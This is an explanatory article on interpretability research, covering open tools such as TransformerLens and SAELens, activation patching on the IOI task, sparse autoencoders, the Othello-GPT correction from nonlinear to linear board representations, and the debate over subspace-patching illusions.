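# Open tools, replication and error correction in interpretability research

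## The claim, the tools and the basic methods

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the training procedure but not the computation a network learns from it, so even the developers of a language model know little about how it works. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for explanations in the network's learned parameters and in the numbers it computes between input and output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses.

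Interpretability is a young field. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers in the mid-2010s mostly inspected single neurons by hand. In 2020, researchers in a programme called "Circuits" proposed that networks consist of readable features joined into understandable algorithms, and later work extended the idea to language models. The field's standards are still changing, and Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for claims that other people can falsify and reproduce.

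Testing a hypothesis about a network's internals requires access to them. Companies with closed models mostly give users text and withhold the internal values. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a student can run the same experiment as the team that published the result.

### The claim and the opposing view

The optimistic claim about this openness is that free software and downloadable models make experiments cheap enough for researchers outside the original team to check published results. On this view, some of those checks find errors serious enough to change a conclusion, and researchers respond by dropping the method, adding the missing control or restating the finding.

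Each part of that claim can fail separately. Perhaps the original authors find most of the errors themselves, or the people who find them work at large laboratories that would have built private tools anyway. Perhaps most checks confirm what everyone believed, or contain mistakes of their own. A correction can also be right and widely read without changing what researchers do. Even when a correction succeeds, it is hard to know whether someone would have found the same error a few months later without the open tools.

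The opposing view also starts from how little money and effort the tools require. On this view, easy access draws many people to the few methods that the tools support best, and those people produce weak papers faster than anyone checks them. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) favour open collaboration and want more of it, but they warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field could be "overwhelmed by studies of uncertain quality". They argue that leading experts verify their work carefully before they publish, but that the wider community has no such assurance. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), who run one of the main open platforms, likewise write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that starting a project now often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt", but that the resulting work is hard to find and nobody has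 organised it. Evidence for this view would be papers that multiply faster than checks, effort concentrated on a few techniques, and methods that stay in use after someone has refuted them.

The two views are partly compatible, because a field could correct its best-known errors and still fill up with small papers that nobody rereads. The two sides disagree about which effect is larger and whether the corrections reach the people who need them.

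### Activation patching and the IOI task

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that some part of the network produces for a given input. GPT-2 small is old and tiny by current standards, but interpretability researchers still often use it. Each of its layers outputs 768 numbers per token, so the ten tokens of "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" give 7,680 numbers after every layer. These numbers are easy to read, but it is hard to find out which of them matter for what the model writes next.

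The standard exercise is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers score it by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment in *MURANO* and found an average logit difference of 3.484 over a batch of such sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one.

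Activation patching needs a second sentence that differs in a controlled way. Take "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". One word has changed, the right answer is now "John", and a model that can do the task will have a negative logit difference. The procedure is then:

1. Run the model on the second, "corrupted" sentence and store its activations.
2. Run it on the first, "clean" sentence, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the stored one.
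3. Let the rest of the network compute as usual, and read off the logit difference.

If the difference drops, the overwritten activation carried information that the answer depended on. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a variant of this test on every attention head in GPT-2 small, at the last token of the prompt. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Instead of step 3, they held all the other heads at their clean values, so that only the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, could react to the change. The heads with the strongest harmful effect when overwritten were head 9 in layer 9, head 6 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10. Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified the same three in 2023, in the paper that made the task famous. They called them "name movers" because they attend to the name that belongs in the blank and copy it to the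 output.

Patching also runs in the other direction, with a clean activation placed into the corrupted run. Lan and colleagues write the score of a component k in this form:

Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with the clean activation at k) − F(corrupted run)

where F is a measure such as the logit difference. A high score means that k alone restores part of the right answer. That is a different finding from the discovery that damage to k spoils the answer, and the two can come apart when one part of a network makes up for the loss of another. Ablation, which removes a component's contribution altogether, can give a third reading. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three name movers with their averages, the logit difference went from 3.484 to 3.520. It rose slightly. They conclude, reasonably, that this test does not show the heads to be necessary, even though the patching test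 had put them at the top of the list.

A patching result therefore depends on the choice of corrupted sentence, patching direction and measure. Lan and colleagues note that switching from logits to probabilities can change how components rank in apparent importance, and that a corrupted prompt can push the network into states it would hardly ever reach on its own.

Researchers use such scores to propose circuits. A model can be drawn as a graph whose nodes are its components and whose edges show how information flows between them. A circuit is a subgraph thought to carry out one task. A good circuit should be faithful, meaning that it still behaves like the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. It should also be minimal, meaning that leaving out any one component makes the match worse.

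### Sparse autoencoders

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but they may not be the right ones. Sharkey and colleagues summarise many findings that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

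Let x be an activation. The encoder turns it into a code z:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

E is a matrix, b is a vector of offsets, and ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = Dz + c

Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary and c is another offset. An entry of z, together with its direction, is called a latent. If only latents 12 and 4,007 are active, at levels 3 and 0.5, then x̂ is three times direction 12, plus half of direction 4,007, plus c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a great many activations so as to minimise

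‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, the gap between the activation and its rewritten version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity in the code and so favours codes that are mostly zeros. The constant λ sets the exchange rate. Raise it and fewer latents fire on each token, at the price of a worse reconstruction. (Trainers usually hold the columns of D to a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could shrink z and stretch D, and escape the penalty without becoming any sparser.)

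Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page describes an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents, so the dictionary has 32 directions for each of the 768 numbers in the activation. People label a latent based on the texts where it is most active. Newer designs change how the code becomes sparse. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest entries, and a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every entry below a learned threshold and leaves the rest unchanged.

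The loss does not measure whether people can understand the latents or what the model does with the activation afterwards. The claims that latents found this way are readable and that the model computes with them each need separate evidence.

### What became open, and what it made cheap

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens, first released in 2022, after he left Anthropic's interpretability team. In its documentation, he recalls his frustration that open-source software served people who wanted to use or train models but offered very little to people who wanted to study their internals. He modelled its core features on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool. The library made patching experiments easier to run. A user can store any activation, then edit, remove or replace it while the model runs, and a browser notebook is enough for a small model. ARENA, the beginners' course that the documentation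 recommends, has a chapter in which students replicate the IOI study. This could be useful because it teaches many people to check a famous result, but it could also be a drawback that they all train on the same one.

For years TransformerLens contained its own rewritten version of every model family, and Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, acknowledges that any difference from the original code could cause bugs. The April 2026 release instead wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the site from which most people download open models, and a test suite compares the library's outputs with those of the original code. The release supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. Much of the field's work depends on software that very few people maintain. Larson became the primary maintainer of TransformerLens in February 2026, when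 his predecessor stepped back.

Large models are hard to study because they need so much memory. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory just to load. The paper's library, NNsight, records an experiment as a graph of operations and can send it to NDIF, a shared service that keeps big models loaded and runs many users' experiments on them. Users add one setting to their code and get back the values they requested, so they can experiment on models they cannot host themselves. To show the need for this, the paper surveys 184 interpretability papers and finds that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied weak models, with scores below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. It attributes this at least partly to engineering barriers. The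 figure is also consistent with the worry about crowding, although it measures which models people chose, not the quality of their findings. NNsight is under active development, and version 0.8.4 dates from November 2026 and includes instructions for AI coding agents.

SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, appeared in 2024 and made SAEs easier to use, as TransformerLens had done for patching. A researcher can train an SAE or load someone else's in a few lines of code. SAELens is now in its sixth major version, and according to its documentation, the SAEs accept activations of the right size from any source, so researchers can use them in work they began with another library.

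Neuronpedia, a website that Johnny Lin started in 2023, requires no coding. Visitors can look up a latent, read the texts that activate it and try steering, which means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations to change what the model writes. Anyone who doubts a latent's label can easily check it against those texts. Lin released the platform's code and four terabytes of data in March 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). The engine that runs the hosted tools followed in August 2026, offered to users and their agents (Lin, 2026, *Introducing*).

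Released SAEs save people from training their own, which a student could not afford to do for every layer of a large model. Bloom published a set for GPT-2 small, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024 for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models. In January 2025 the company Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models, one of them with 70 billion parameters (Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025), *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The most complete set is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025)), released in December 2025. It includes SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which predict a component's output from its input, and versions that span several layers. But the same team says in Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that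 it has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs".

By 2026 the remaining difficulty is mostly in using the tools together. In August, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared their framework, Murano, with other libraries and found that none of the others they examined directly covered all seven common operations on their list. People who combine libraries therefore have to translate names and formats, a problem Murano is meant to fix. By their count, the core of the sweep over every head in GPT-2 small takes 17 statements in Murano and 35 in nnsight, both small numbers. Lin and colleagues list further additions, including updates to circuit-tracer, a library for tracing a model's computation. They also list a community project by Zach Goldfine in which a coding agent is given the name of a paper, attempts to replicate it on a small model and submits the result for review.

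### Reproduction, reimplementation and replication

A check can mean several things, and the tools do not make them all equally cheap.

Reproduction means running the original code on the original data to check whether it gives the same numbers. It catches figures copied wrongly into the paper, manual steps that were never written down, and software that has changed since the experiment. TransformerLens is a current example of the last problem. Its old loading function adjusted a model's weights by default and the new one does not, so a notebook moved to version 3.0 can return different activations unless the user turns on a compatibility mode. Reproduction cannot catch a bug in the original code, because it runs the same code again.

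Reimplementation means rewriting an experiment's code from its description. Two people seldom make the same mistake independently, so a bug in either version usually shows up as a mismatch in the results, as does any choice the paper left out. If both teams use the same library, they share its bugs, and the comparison can miss them. A mismatch also doesn't show which version is wrong. Bayat Makou and colleagues call their two case studies reproductions, but they rewrote the experiments in their own software, and their results are typical of reimplementations. The main IOI heads matched the published result. A secondary finding, about heads that influence where the name movers attend, held for two of the three name movers and reversed slightly for the third. In the other study, on a direction in Llama 2 that separates true statements from false ones, the intervention scores were within 0.03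 of the originals, but the accuracy of some simple classifiers differed by up to 10.5 percentage points. A difference like that could come from a data split, a library default or an error in either version.

Replication means testing the same claim with new data, a new model or a changed method, such as adding a control that the original lacked. It can show that a numerically correct result is narrower than the paper claimed, for example because the pattern holds only for one sentence template or only in GPT-2 small. It can also show that the result is an artefact of the measurement. Released models and SAEs matter most for this kind of check because they supply more test cases. Its failures are also the hardest to interpret, because more has changed from the original study. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism in a neural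 network. A third study, in 2025, established that both were partly right and that their experimental methods had made their results impossible to compare.

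## The Othello model: a board representation thought nonlinear was found to be linear

Othello is a board game for two players on an 8×8 grid. Two black and two white discs start on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of the moves so far doesn't directly show who holds which square.

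In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on such lists and called it Othello-GPT. It has 8 layers and represents each move with 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is the 60 squares on which a player can put a disc, and its only training task was to predict the next move. The researchers gave it no rules, no board and no information about which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. Nearly all later work uses the second, "synthetic" version. This version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% after Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it and trained again.

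A person would find legal moves by keeping track of the board. Li and colleagues wanted to know whether the network also computed the state of the board as a step in making its prediction.

### Reading the board with probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. Here the property was whether a square was black, white or empty.

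Li and colleagues compared two kinds of probe. A linear probe takes the activation x and computes Wx, which is one weighted sum of the 512 numbers for each of the three answers, and the highest score wins. A nonlinear probe puts a hidden layer in between and computes W₁ReLU(W₂x), so it can combine pieces of information before it answers. These were the error rates at the best layer for each:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
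| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on an untrained one. The probes' error rates were close to what a probe would get if it identified every empty square correctly and guessed the colour of the others at random. That error rate would be about 23.5%, half the 47% error from always answering "empty".

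A nonlinear probe can succeed just because it is strong enough to work out the board from the moves by itself. The untrained network is a control for this, and adding a hidden layer to the probe hardly helped there. Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used what the probe had found. They chose one square to change in a position and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output matched the altered board. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. On positions that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

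This was good evidence that the network computes a representation of the board and uses it. Li and colleagues also concluded that the representation was "nonlinear in an essential way", but this second conclusion later turned out to be wrong.

### Why it mattered whether the code was linear

Many interpretability researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store each feature as a direction in activation space and that how far the activation extends along that direction gives the feature's value. This is plausible partly because networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, so a later layer can read such a feature with a single weighted sum. Steering and sparse autoencoders also rely on this hypothesis.

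Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample because the edits showed that the network used its board representation, yet no direction seemed to correspond to "this square is black". Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, wrote that a nonlinear representation would have made him notably more pessimistic about the field. According to Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the representation was linear and the probe was doing its own computation on top of it, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, had thought the representation was nonlinear.

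### Nanda's reanalysis

Li and colleagues had released the trained weights, the game data and their code. Nanda used all three in 2023 as an experiment in doing research quickly. He had his main results after about 20 hours of work over two and a half days, though the write-up took much longer. He did not retrain the network, so a difference between models could not explain his different conclusion.

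He began with activation patching and noticed that some neurons were active on every other move. One of them, neuron 1393 in layer 5, seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves to a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2, and on even-numbered moves to the same squares with the colours swapped. This rule is simpler if the discs are labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, where "mine" means a disc of the player whose turn it is. These labels also suit the network's task better, because it predicts moves for both sides and the rules are the same for both.

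The first two moves of a game show how the original labels hid this. In Li and colleagues' notation, letters mark rows and numbers mark columns. Black opens on C5, which turns the white disc on D5 black. White replies on C4, which traps the black disc on D4 between two white discs, on C4 and E4, and turns it white.

| Position | C5 | D4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After move 1, white to play | black, "theirs" | black, "theirs" |
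| After move 2, black to play | black, "mine" | white, "theirs" |

The disc on C5 stays black but its relative label changes, while the disc on D4 changes colour but keeps its label. Suppose the network stores a number m for each square, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and a number t for whose turn it is, which is +1 for black and −1 for white. A disc is then black exactly when m × t = +1.

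A linear probe for colour can only compute a score of the form am + bt + c, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. Black discs occur at (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the scores for those two cases add up to 2c, so c must be positive. White discs occur at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the scores also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of a, b and c satisfies both conditions, even though the probe has access to both m and t. With the relative labels, a linear probe needs only m.

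A hidden layer is enough to combine m with t. Nanda speculated that the original nonlinear probe had learned to do this.

For his own test, he trained separate linear probes on odd and even moves. Within each group t is constant, so colour is linear again. Both probes were nearly perfect, and each transferred fairly well to the other group once he reversed its output. He left out the first and last five moves of every game, which made his task somewhat easier than the original. He also edited activations for a handful of positions by reversing their coordinate along a probe direction. The edits mostly worked, but he had to tune their strength, and he called them the weakest part of the investigation.

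### The joint paper

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) filled these gaps with full games and a systematic benchmark. Andrew Lee of the University of Michigan ran all the experiments. Wattenberg, whose prediction had been wrong, joined as a co-author and helped edit the paper. The acknowledgements include thanks to the original team for releasing its work.

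On the same public synthetic model, linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy, and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and empty reached 99.6%.

The two papers report different baselines for untrained networks. Li and colleagues' linear probes were right about 73% of the time, whereas the 2023 paper reports between 34% and 37%, which is lower than always guessing "empty" scored in the first study. The two teams may have scored their probes differently. The main comparison still holds because 99.6% is far above either figure, but mixing numbers from the two papers will give a wrong idea of how much training adds.

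Nanda and colleagues' interventions were much simpler than the original ones. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer. Over 1,000 test positions, this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Adding the "empty" direction instead erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. These results are stronger evidence than the probe accuracies because they show that the network's later computation depends on the directions the probes found.

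The paper describes its results as adding to the first study without contradicting it, which is generous to the first study. The results strengthened the finding that the network computes a board and uses it, but they overturned the claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear, at least when the board is described from the current player's side.

The paper also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. It may use shortcuts when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But editing the board representation still changed its late-game predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors against 1.988, so the network was still using that representation.

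This is about as clean a correction as open materials could produce, but Nanda was not a typical user of free software. He had no part in the first study, but he had years of relevant experience, had written the library that the analysis used, and received comments on his draft from Olah, Wattenberg and two other authors of the original paper. He wrote that his experience had helped a great deal and that he had probably been lucky. The case is therefore better evidence that experts can check results with little effort than that a crowd of newcomers can check them.

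The contribution of the release itself is harder to judge. Nanda wrote that he could not have done the project without it. But the training data are random legal games, which anyone can generate, and the network is small. In *othello gpt 0* (2025), the blogger alfredclwong trained a 6-million-parameter version for a 6×6 board. It predicted legal moves 99.97% of the time, and linear probes again suggested that it represented the board. Olah had already guessed the answer. Someone would probably have found the linear representation without the public weights, though it would have taken longer than a weekend.

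### What later studies confirmed and qualified

The linear result has held up well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that the linear code generally became clearer in later layers of the deeper models and affected predictions at certain layers. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) rebuilt the linear probes and reported near-perfect edits. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision. This result bears more on whether such models learn a board at all than on whether the code is linear.

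A network could also hold a second copy of the board that the probes had missed. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked this by training a probe to 99.4% accuracy, removing its directions from the activations and training another. The new probe scored 33%, no better than chance among three answers. They concluded that the representation is unique, but the test rules out only a second linear copy, because a linear probe can miss a nonlinear one, as happened in earlier work on this model.

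*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), by an independent researcher, compared the old scores with a stronger baseline. Garg trained classifiers on a simple description of each game that recorded which player had placed each disc but ignored flips. They reached 80% accuracy on black, white and empty without any information from the network. The linear black-or-white probe reached 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. For "mine" and "theirs", the same kind of baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%, which Garg estimates is 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline. This supports the 2023 correction and makes it more precise, since most of what a raw accuracy in the seventies seemed to show about the board was available from the move list.

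Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether a collection of separate directions is the right description. A standard set of linear probes has 192 of them, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares, and treats them as unrelated. Their probe learns one vector r for each square, one vector f for each label, and a matrix B that it computes from the activation. The score for label c on square s is

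rₛᵀ B f_c

This probe also reached 99% accuracy, using 56,582 parameters compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Edits based on it worked too. B is a linear function of the activation, so the score is as well, and Lee and colleagues could recover the old probe directions from the new probe's parameters. The 2023 finding therefore stands, but the directions may reflect a more organised code that represents squares and labels separately. Two of the three authors, Viégas and Wattenberg, had also co-written the 2022 paper, so members of the original team were still revising its account four years later.

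The most serious qualification is that a readable board does not prove the network follows the rules reliably. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on the version trained on championship games. That network can treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it, allowing a next move after one opening and rejecting it after another. It also produces mostly invalid games when a small share of its moves are replaced with other legal ones. The synthetic version did not show this failure, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. Their linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves using the activations after layer 5, but they left open whether the directions the probes found have any causal effect on the network's moves.

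## Subspace patching: an intervention can work for the wrong reason

In the Othello work, researchers tested directions by adding them to the network's activations. Activation patching along a direction is a more controlled test because the new value comes from a real run of the model. In 2023, three researchers argued that such a patch can succeed on a direction that has no role in the network's normal computation. Several inventors of the leading search method replied that the patches had found something real. The two teams ran the same experiment on the same open model and got nearly the same numbers, so they mostly disagree about how to interpret them.

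### From a whole component to one direction

Ordinary patching overwrites a component's entire output. This is often too coarse, because one attention head or MLP layer can carry several features. If the network stores a feature along a direction, overwriting the activation's coordinate along that direction should be enough to patch the feature.

Let x be an activation in the base run, which the researcher wants to change, and x_source the matching activation in the source run. Let v be a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

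x + (v·x_source − v·x)v

The bracketed term is the difference between the two runs' coordinates along v. Adding that multiple of v gives the base activation the source's coordinate and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. The same method works for several directions at once, so researchers call it subspace patching.

Finding v is difficult because a feature can lie at any angle to the individual neurons. In 2023, Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu and others published a search method called distributed alignment search (DAS). The user writes a small causal model of the task, such as "work out which position the repeated name is in, then output the other name", and picks one variable in it. With the network's parameters fixed, DAS then adjusts v by gradient descent until patching along v makes the network answer as if that variable had its source value. DAS scores a direction only by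 the network's final answer, regardless of how the change reached the output.

### How a patch can create the effect it measures

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) starts from two conditions that any successful patch must meet. The coordinate along v must differ between the two runs, or the patch changes nothing. Changing that coordinate must also be able to affect the output. A direction that the network uses for the feature meets both conditions, but so can a mixture of two unrelated directions. One tracks the feature but has no effect downstream ("causally disconnected"). The other can affect the output but normally has the same value in both runs ("dormant").

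A component with activation (f, 0) is enough to show this, where f is the feature and the second number is always 0. The output depends only on the second number. In the base run f = −1, in the source run f = +1, and the patched direction is v = (1, 1)/√2.

1. The coordinate along v is −1/√2 in the base run and 1/√2 in the source run, a difference of √2.
2. Multiplying v by √2 gives (1, 1).
3. Adding this to the base activation (−1, 0) gives (0, 1).

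| Patch | Activation afterwards | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| First number only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Along v | (0, 1) | 1 |

In normal runs this component never influences the output, and copying over the whole source activation has no effect either. Only patching along v changes the output, and it produces an activation that occurred in neither run. Makelov and colleagues also prove that, when the dormant direction is strictly constant, mixing it equally with the other direction gives the largest effect. An optimiser rewarded only for changing the answer will therefore tend to find such a mixture.

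Their own toy network also includes a genuine route from input to output. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is always x. The third number carries the signal to the output. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Because both patches give the same output, we can't tell from it which direction the network normally relies on.

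### The test in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues took their real case from the IOI task. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) that signal to the later name movers which of the two name positions to avoid. This signal is binary, so a single direction could plausibly carry it.

The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that send this signal and those that receive it, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little to the task. It computes 3,072 hidden numbers and multiplies them by a matrix W_out to get 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs for a token. Because W_out goes from 3,072 dimensions to 768, its null space, the set of directions it maps to zero, has at least 2,304 dimensions. Changing the hidden numbers along these directions cannot affect anything downstream.

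The researchers trained one DAS direction on the MLP's hidden numbers and another on the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. They trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. In the test, the base and source sentences differed only in the order of the two names, so a successful patch should make the model choose the wrong name. The main score was the fractional drop in logit difference:

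1 − (logit difference after the patch ÷ logit difference before it)

It is 0% when the patch has no effect, and above 100% when the patched model tends to rate the wrong name as more likely. They also reported interchange accuracy, the share of patches that flipped the prediction.

| Patch | Drop in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
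| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers dropped the part of the direction that W_out sends to zero (the null-space part), even though that part has no effect by itself. This matches the two-number example. As the example would predict, the direction's two parts had similar lengths (about 0.65 and 0.75), and the null-space part separated the two name orders much better than the other part did.

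The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect when its null-space part was removed. Every direction in the residual stream can affect something downstream, so the "null space" in the last row contains the directions that don't affect where the three name movers attend. The residual-stream direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with one that the researchers had computed separately, from how the name movers' attention responds to small changes. Two random directions would score about 0.03. Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different values along it for the two name orders. DAS therefore found a direction that held up under further tests in the residual stream, but a doubtful one elsewhere.

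A single direction might be too small to capture what the MLP does, so the team repeated the experiment with 100 dimensions. The drop in logit difference grew to 62%, and interchange accuracy rose to 13%. When the team split each direction into its two parts and patched all the parts separately, the drop shrank to 17% and accuracy fell to 2%.

The most persuasive control used an MLP with random weights. The researchers trained a DAS direction on its hidden activations, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change in the random MLP's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the direction in the trained MLP had. A random MLP cannot have learned anything about names, so a DAS direction with this kind of effect is no evidence that the layer has learned the feature. The paper gives no exact figure for this experiment.

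### Cancelling signals and the case for a common problem

Another description of these results is that the component contains two real signals about f that normally cancel, and subspace patching reveals one of them. In the two-number example, with a second direction u = (1, −1)/√2, the output equals (v·x − u·x)/√2. On any normal activation (f, 0), the two terms contribute f/2 and −f/2, which cancel. Patching along v changes only the first term.

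Makelov and colleagues accept that this reading is mathematically possible. They think it unlikely for the MLP, partly because of the random-weights result and partly because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare. Researchers have found heads that work against each other, so cancellation happens in language models. But the argument made by Makelov and colleagues also implies that a suitable direction probably exists in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be surprising if all of those layers held a pair of cancelling signals.

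The argument for expecting such directions has two steps. First, W_out can write any direction in the residual stream, because it has full rank and its input has more dimensions than its output. Some direction in the hidden numbers will therefore produce whatever later heads respond to. Second, the MLP reads the residual stream, so its hidden numbers will usually track any feature present there, even if the layer doesn't use it. The nonlinearity could destroy that information, but the researchers report a good linear fit (r² of about 0.8 or more) between distances and angles before the nonlinearity and those in the null space after it, in every layer of GPT-2 small except the first. The appendix has "TODO" where it should cite the supporting table and figure by number. The argument is plausible, but the paper demonstrates the effect in only two tasks.

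### Factual recall and model editing

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each of 40 pairs of facts, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it from one prompt to the other would change the model's answer. For example, patching from a prompt about the Colosseum should make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They repeated this across layers, and the patches very often changed the answer. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, and so did patching along the directions once the researchers removed their null-space part.

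This bears on a popular method for editing what a model "knows". ROME, by Kevin Meng and colleagues, changes a fact by adding a simple matrix to W_out in one layer:

W_out + abᵀ

For an activation x, the edit adds (b·x)a to the layer's output, where a and b are vectors. So b determines which activations trigger the edit, and a determines what it writes. Patching the same layer along v adds (v·x_source − v·x)W_out v. If, for a particular x, a equals this expression and b·x = 1, the edit and the patch have exactly the same effect on the layer's output at that token. The edit is permanent and also acts on other tokens, but the researchers found that this barely changed the answers.

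They also went from edits to patches, looking for an intervention along a single direction that would closely imitate each ROME edit. The vector could have any length. In layers 20 to 35, the imitation and the edit were very similar. Without its null-space part, the imitation barely raised the probability of the new answer.

Peter Hase and colleagues had already found that ROME can work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues suggest that this happens because an edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer that had nothing to do with recalling the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stored the fact, though this is not a defect in an editing tool, whose purpose is to change the model. Makelov and colleagues mainly measured the probability of the new answer and did not test whether related facts changed as they should.

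### The reply from the method's inventors

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such directions will be common in MLP layers but reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how a network's representations are arranged, and think a good method should be able to find them.

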